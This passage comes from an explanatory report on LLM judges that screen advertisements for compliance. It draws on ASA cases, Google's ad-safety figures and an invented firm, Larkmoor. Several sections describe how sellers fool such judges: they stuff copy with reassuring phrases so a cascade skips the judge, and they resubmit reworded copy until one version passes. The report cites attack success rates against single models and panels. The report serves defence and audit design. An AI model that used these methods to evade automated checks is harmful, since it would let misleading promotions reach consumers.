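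On the stuffed promotions for "fair, clear and not misleading", the cascade got every verdict wrong. The LLM judge alone had an accuracy of 0.92 on the same promotions, but the cascade never sent them to it because the inserted phrases had pushed the first scores outside the band. The first method counts phrases, so adding good phrases to a misleading promotion made it score as clearly compliant. The same manipulation therefore caused the wrong verdict and kept the LLM judge from checking it.

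The cascade saved little, because it still sent 89% of the original promotions to the judge. Its accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.85 for the judge alone. The phrase counter decided the other 11%, the cases where it was most confident, and by a rough estimate got only about four in ten of them right. The estimate is based on few promotions and assumes that the judge would have been as accurate on these cases as on the rest. The cascade should have been about 11% faster than the judge alone, but in the experiment it was slower because both methods shared a rate-limited service.

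A safer cascade would let the first check hold back a promotion but never approve one. A misleading promotion stuffed with reassuring phrases would then always reach the judge. The first check would still hold back honest promotions that contain alarming words, so someone would have to review what it holds back. The judge would also process nearly all promotions, but it already did in Sarkar's test.

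### Panels of judges

If several judges vote, a trick has to fool most of them. Al Masoud and colleagues call this the strongest mitigation in experiments by Maloyan and Namiot (2025), where attackers evaded single defences 32 to 67% of the time. Against individual models, 50 to 68% of attacks succeeded on open-source models and 27 to 44% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A committee of seven models with different architectures reduced the success rate to between 10 and 19%.

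How much voting helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose seven judges each pass 20% of misleading promotions, and the majority decides.

| How the errors arise | Misleading promotions that the panel passes |
|---|---|
| Each judge errs independently | 3% |
| 15% of promotions fool all seven; other errors are independent | 15% |
| The same 20% of promotions fool all seven | 20% |

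If seven judges all make the same mistakes, the operator pays for seven and gets the protection of one. Majority voting can also make a panel easier to fool than a single judge. If a manipulation fools each of seven judges 60% of the time, independently, it fools the majority 71% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that majority voting didn't reliably protect judges from empty replies and sometimes made matters worse.

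Requiring all seven judges to approve a promotion would stop more attacks but also raise many more false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of compliant promotions and their errors are independent, the panel would wrongly flag about 30% of them.

The judges on a panel should differ in ways that matter for the likely manipulations. They can come from different developers, and one can read an image of the promotion while another works from a list of its claims. A firm that used a model to write the copy should leave that model's family off the panel, since models tend to favour their own output. The operator can check whether these differences help by counting how often the judges pass the same misleading promotions.

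Some errors remain no matter how different the models are. If all seven judges read only Larkmoor's advertisement, none can find out that the rate averaged 4% or that a repayment may take 90 days.

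## Checks outside the judge

The facts Larkmoor left out of its advertisement have to come from the firm, its records or its customers. Checking those sources also makes the system harder to game, because a seller can't change a payment record by rewording an advertisement.

### What the copy can't settle

An advertisement described a Tommee Tippee product as "expertly engineered to prevent colic". A reader can't tell from those words whether the product works. The company admitted to the ASA that it had no documentary evidence that the product could prevent colic in babies who didn't already have it, and the ASA ruled against the advertisement.

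A judge sometimes needs the date of an advertisement and the legal status of the medicine to determine which rule applies. Lewis Silkin's *ASA Targets Oral GLP-1 Advertising In Latest Weight-loss Medicines Rulings* (2026) describes a pharmacy that invited people to join a waiting list for a weight-loss tablet. The advertisement appeared on 1 June 2026, ten days before the first tablet of that kind received UK authorisation, so it promoted an unlicensed medicine. After authorisation, the same wording would have broken the ban on advertising prescription-only medicines to the public.

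An ad's audience can matter as much as its wording. Domino's advertised cookies on YouTube during a video about the game Minecraft, although UK rules forbid aiming ads for such foods at under-16s. According to Mondaq's *ASA Monthly Insights August 2025* (2025), the company had excluded signed-in users under 18 and videos that YouTube classes as made for children. The ASA still upheld the complaint because Minecraft is very popular with under-16s and the video would appeal to children, so the same copy might have complied if it had run during a different video.

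An advertisement's link can also contradict its small print. A video advertisement from the weight-loss company Voy showed a pill and the words "Oral weight support", with smaller text that referred to a food supplement. LBC's *Four supplement pill ads banned for misleading audiences* reports that the ASA found viewers would probably think of the new prescription tablets, and that the small print didn't change this impression. The advertisement also linked to a website that featured prescription-only medicines, and a judge given only the copy wouldn't see that website.

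Larkmoor's advertisement raises several questions of this kind:

| Question | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| What have customers actually earned? | Larkmoor's record of past rates |
| How long does repayment take? | The customer terms and payment records |
| Does Larkmoor charge for withdrawals? | The fee schedule |
| Who sees the advertisement? | Targeting settings and audience data |

### Asking for proof

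The advertising code, as quoted in a 2012 ASA ruling on infant drops, requires marketers to hold documentary proof of objective claims before they submit an advertisement for publication. A platform can therefore ask for documents that the advertiser should already have. If Larkmoor inserts "Our clients can absorb a total loss", the platform can ask to see the customer assessments behind it. If Larkmoor has none, the sentence must be removed regardless of the judge's score.

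Somebody also has to assess the documents. The ASA's *Tread carefully* describes an advertiser that supported a claim about potty training with an online questionnaire answered by just over 2,000 parents. The ASA rejected this evidence because nobody had independently verified the answers and the data didn't account for other things that might affect when a child is trained.

In *Nutraceutical ads lack scientific proof for health claims*, Bhardwaj reports similar problems in India. The country's advertising regulator investigated 60 advertisements for health supplements and found that all of them broke its code. Thirty-one advertisers contested the objections, but none provided adequate proof. Some relied on research about an ingredient to support a claim about the finished product, so checking that a seller has attached a study isn't enough. The regulator was acting on existing concerns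 about such claims, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often supplement advertisers lack evidence.

No platform could examine an evidence file for every promotion, but an LLM can pick out the claims that need one. Mondaq's *ASA Pulse Report On Environmental Claims In Online Advertising* describes a project in which the ASA's system screened 7.7 million advertisements and found environmental claims in 61,000. LLMs then classified the claims as absolute, such as "sustainable", or comparative. About three quarters were absolute, and these generally need stronger evidence. The models could find such claims without deciding whether they were true.

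Comparing a promotion with the product page is cheaper. A model can read the advertisement beside Larkmoor's customer terms and list contradictions and important conditions that the advertisement omits. If the terms mention the 90-day wait, the comparison should reveal it. However, Larkmoor wrote both documents, so consistency between them proves little. Larkmoor can also change the page after approval, so the operator should keep a dated copy and check the page again while the advertisement is running.

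Advertiser verification establishes who is behind the promotion. Larkmoor could prove its identity and still mislead its customers. But once the platform knows the business, it can apply penalties and submission limits to that business instead of to an account that Larkmoor can abandon.

### How the ASA combines AI and expert review

The ASA built its Active Ad Monitoring system to find problems in advertisements that are already running. The system collects advertisements from social media, search engines and websites, along with influencer posts. AI models pick out those relevant to a project and flag possible breaches, and ASA experts decide whether to act.

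The system scanned nearly 60 million advertisements and supported 36 projects in 2025, according to Mondaq's *ASA And CAP Annual Report 2025*. In the first half of 2026, it scanned another 40 million, and the ASA's data science work identified 168 cases for investigation, according to Lewis Silkin's *What You Need To Know From The ASA's Latest Strategy* (2026). An LLM did not necessarily compare each scanned advertisement with the whole code. In the environmental project, fewer than 1% of the advertisements screened contained a relevant claim.

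The Media Leader's *ASA’s AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* attributes 68 formal rulings in 2025 to the system, 23% of all those published. It also credits the system with getting 22,383 ads amended or removed, but the ASA's *Annual Report 2025* attributes that total to the regulator's work in general. None of these counts measures how many breaches the system missed.

Compliance figures can also miss evasive advertisements. Lewis Silkin reports that enforcement had raised compliance with the ASA's notice on weight-loss medicines to 99% by January 2026. The ASA uses its monitoring system to measure how advertisers respond to enforcement. If the system fails to recognise a new euphemism for a medicine, an advertisement that uses it will look compliant.

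### The alcohol trial

The best evidence of how well an LLM checks real UK advertisements is the ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025) on alcohol. The regulator collected nearly 6,000 paid advertisements from one month in early 2025, including some for venues and alcohol-free drinks. An LLM checked the words and pictures in each against all of Section 18, the code's alcohol rules. Its prompt contained the rules, examples from earlier rulings, and principles that ASA experts use. The model gave a reason for each flag, and staff with expertise in alcohol advertising reviewed every flagged advertisement.

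The experts found possible breaches in about 40% of the flagged advertisements. The ASA also tested a sample of advertisements that the model hadn't flagged, and estimated that the model caught about 65% of all advertisements with possible issues. For every 100 such advertisements, the model caught about 65, missed about 35 and flagged nearly 100 others that the experts cleared.

How reliable the 65% is depends on the size of the unflagged sample, which the ASA doesn't give. Suppose 4% of all the advertisements had possible issues. At the reported rates, about 1.5% of the unflagged ones would have them, or about 7 in a sample of 500. Finding 7 would be consistent with a catch rate anywhere from about 50% to a little over 80%.

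After expert review and statistical analysis, the ASA judged 96% of advertisements for alcoholic drinks very likely compliant and 2% very likely non-compliant, each with a margin of one percentage point. The other 2% were borderline. About 48% of advertisements for alcohol-free drinks had possible problems, almost all because the alcohol content was missing or unclear.

The model did well on definite rules such as this one, but the ASA found that rules that need contextual or subjective judgement were still hard to automate. The model could recognise some implied claims, though. In a mock-up based on a real case, it flagged "Gentle on the Waistline" as a claim about weight control, and the experts agreed.

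The trial doesn't show how the model would handle copy written to get past it. The advertisers probably didn't know that an LLM would assess their work, so the 65% applies to ordinary advertisements. The ASA also checked the model against expert opinion and didn't survey consumers. The experts who reviewed the unflagged sample could have missed some of the same problems as the model.

Human reviewers who see only the advertisements the judge flags can correct false alarms but won't find false passes. They may also give too much weight to the judge's reason for a flag, so, like a test panel, they should record their own view of the advertisement before they read that reason.

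### The 2026 report on health advertising

In October 2026 the ASA published a larger study of health and wellness advertising. Nicolle (2026), in *Thousands of supplement ads at risk of non-compliance, ASA investigation finds*, reports that the ASA analysed 309,000 relevant ads and identified the seven topics that concerned it most. The riskiest were mushroom supplements, research peptides, and products for colic and reflux in babies. In every category reviewed, the ASA rated more than 86% of the ads as a medium or high compliance risk.

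That doesn't mean 86% of the 309,000 broke the rules, because the seven topics stood out for being worrying and a medium risk isn't a finding of breach. LBC's *Babies at risk of serious harm or even death thanks to adverts* describes a smaller check, in which the ASA rated 59% of 350 advertisements for baby products and services (about 200) as high risk. The ASA selected 60 for follow-up because of possible physical harm.

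Text that looks like a disclosure may not change what a product is. Lewis Silkin's *From AI Sweeps To Green Claims* (2026), which reports a talk by the ASA's chief executive, explains that labelling peptides "research only" makes no difference if the product is an unlicensed medicine. A judge that gives the label credit would make the same mistake as one that accepts a compliance statement stuffed into the copy.

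### What Google's 99% measures

Google makes a much stronger claim for its own checks. *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* states that in 2025 Google's systems "caught over 99% of policy-violating ads before they ever served". Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* defines the figure more carefully, stating that of the 8.3 billion advertisements Google blocked or removed, it stopped over 99% before anyone saw them.

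If *B* is the number that Google blocked before anyone saw them, *A* the number it removed afterwards, and *U* the number of violations it never detected, then

Google's figure = *B* / (*B* + *A*)

Share of all violations caught before running = *B* / (*B* + *A* + *U*)

If Google blocks 99 violating advertisements before they run, removes 1 later and never notices another 100, its figure is 99%, even though it blocked just under half of the violations in advance. The figure leaves out violations that Google never finds. If Google stopped checking advertisements that were already running, it would remove none later and the figure would rise to 100%.

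The 8.3 billion figure also covers much more than misleading copy. The report attributes 421.5 million of the blocked or removed advertisements, about 5%, to misrepresentation and gives no separate early-detection rate for them. Even by Google's count, people may have seen up to 83 million of all the blocked or removed advertisements before Google removed them.

Google also reports that it reduced incorrect suspensions of advertisers by 80%, but doesn't say how many there were before. The reduction matters to honest firms, but they can also lose sales when a platform wrongly rejects a single advertisement without suspending their account.

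### Auditing promotions that passed

To estimate *U*, an operator must have people check a random sample of the promotions it passed. The invented example below starts with 1,000,000 promotions, of which 2% are misleading. The judge wrongly flags 5% of the compliant ones. It catches 90% of the misleading ones at first, but only 30% after sellers learn to manipulate it.

| | Catches 90% | Catches 30% |
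|---|---|---|
| Misleading, flagged | 18,000 | 6,000 |
| Compliant, flagged | 49,000 | 49,000 |
| Misleading, passed | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Compliant, passed | 931,000 | 931,000 |
| Expected misleading promotions in 1,000 random passes | About 2 | About 15 |

The audit shows that the judge is missing more misleading copy, but an operator that watched only the flags could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The total number of flags falls from 67,000 to 55,000, which could suggest that advertisers are behaving better. Reviewers also uphold only 11% of the flags, down from 27%, which makes the judge look too strict. The operator might respond by lowering the threshold for passing, which would let even more misleading copy through.

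Suppose the operator investigates whenever an audit of 1,000 passes finds at least six misleading promotions. While the judge still catches 90%, about 2% of audits would trigger an investigation by chance. After the fall to 30%, fewer than 1% of audits would fail to trigger one. Smaller declines are harder to detect. If the catch rate fell only to 80%, an audit would contain about four misleading promotions on average and would trigger an investigation only about a quarter of the time. Combining several audits would make such declines easier to detect.

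Auditors' false reports can outnumber the real violations they find. If they call 1% of compliant promotions misleading, they will report about ten false cases in each audit, compared with two real ones when the judge is working well. A second reviewer should therefore examine every reported case without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Both reviewers need the product terms and the advertiser's evidence, or they will miss the same facts as the judge.

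The sample must also include promotions that a lightweight first check approved without sending them to the judge, since Sarkar's cascade made its errors on such promotions. The operator may want to look more closely at promotions that passed after several rejections or reached many people, but it should keep those results separate from the random sample. Combining them would bias the estimate unless the operator corrected for how it chose the extra promotions.

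Auditing 1,000 promotions adds little work to reviewing 67,000 flags, even though each audited promotion takes longer to check, so an operator could repeat the audit often.

### What complaints can and can't find

Complaints come from people who noticed something wrong. Larkmoor's customers may not notice until they ask for their money and have to wait. Some may never ask, or may blame themselves for misunderstanding the offer. In the alcohol trial, the ASA found potentially problematic advertisements that had drawn no public complaints.

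In 2024, the ASA had 33,903 advertisements amended or withdrawn. Only 6% of these came from complaints, and the rest came from proactive work with the monitoring system. The gap is partly because one project can remove thousands of similar advertisements at once. Still, an operator that judged its system by the number of complaints would miss most of the problem.

Complaints can also supply facts that monitoring would miss. The Domino's case began when somebody saw the cookies advertised during a game popular with children. A customer who has waited 90 days for a repayment can report how long Larkmoor takes to pay, which a judge may not know. An operator can match complaints to copy the judge passed and use confirmed cases to retest the judge. It shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the passes were correct.

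### Limits on resubmission and feedback

In the earlier example, where each independent attempt had a 5% chance of a false pass, allowing three attempts instead of 20 would cut the seller's chance of success from 64% to 14%. If the judge passes compliant promotions 85% of the time, and each attempt is again independent, 99.7% of them would still pass within three attempts. A limit would therefore block few honest sellers when the judge's errors are random.

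A judge's errors often persist across attempts. It may object to an accurate technical term every time it appears, so an honest advertiser could use up all three attempts without getting approval. After the last rejection, the case should go to a person who can see every earlier version and decide whether the problem is in the promotion or the judge.

The limit has to apply to the product and the verified business. If it applied to each piece of text, Larkmoor could change one word and start again. The ASA is exploring ways to link advertisements from the same campaign, to review them in context and avoid duplicated work. A platform could use similar links to recognise resubmissions.

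Withholding the reasons for a rejection would slow down dishonest sellers, but honest sellers might then remove useful information because they wrongly thought it had caused the rejection. A firm that has done nothing wrong also needs the reasons before it can challenge the decision.

The content of the reason may matter more than whether the seller gets one. If the judge objects to the word "savings", Larkmoor can replace it with "money" and change nothing else. If the judge instead objects that the advertisement doesn't explain how long repayment takes, Larkmoor has to add that information or lie about it, and comparing the advertisement with Larkmoor's terms could expose a lie. The operator can then check the next version against the original objection.

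Sharing numerical scores is harder to justify. They let a seller see whether a small change has moved the copy closer to a pass, but they don't show an honest firm what to correct. A reasonable compromise would be to give sellers the rule, the relevant words and the missing information, but keep the score and the examples the judge uses private. Nobody appears to have measured how this would affect honest firms' corrections or how often misleading promotions pass.

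Advertisers can also get help outside the checking system. CAP's Copy Advice service handled more than 4,300 individual queries in 2025, Mondaq reports. An adviser can ask what the firm sells and what evidence it has, and doesn't have to reveal how a judge scores particular phrases.

### Who is responsible after a pass

In the UK, an advertiser remains responsible for its promotion after an LLM judge has approved it. Mondaq's *Marketing Using AI* explains that marketers must decide whether their advertisements comply and can't delegate responsibility for that decision to an AI system. For financial promotions, the FCA's central rule makes the firm responsible, and buying a compliance tool doesn't transfer that responsibility to the tool's developer.

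Even human approval doesn't protect an advertisement from a later ruling against it. Clearcast, which checks UK television advertisements before broadcast, cleared a shower gel advertisement because it thought the advertisement showed that the product was inclusive. According to Mondaq, the ASA later ruled that the advertisement perpetuated a racial stereotype, although the advertiser hadn't intended it to.

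Platforms make the same point in their contracts. In a case about an infant pillow, Google told the ASA that its terms made advertisers responsible for following the law and the CAP Code. Those terms divide responsibility between Google and the advertiser, but they don't determine what a platform owes consumers or regulators. According to Lewis Silkin, the ASA wants platforms and other intermediaries to take more responsibility.

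A firm should still keep the judge's verdicts, because they show what the firm checked and when. The verdicts can also be used against the firm. If they show that the judge flagged Larkmoor's missing repayment terms, and that Larkmoor got a pass by changing "savings" to "money", Larkmoor would struggle to claim that it hadn't known about the problem.
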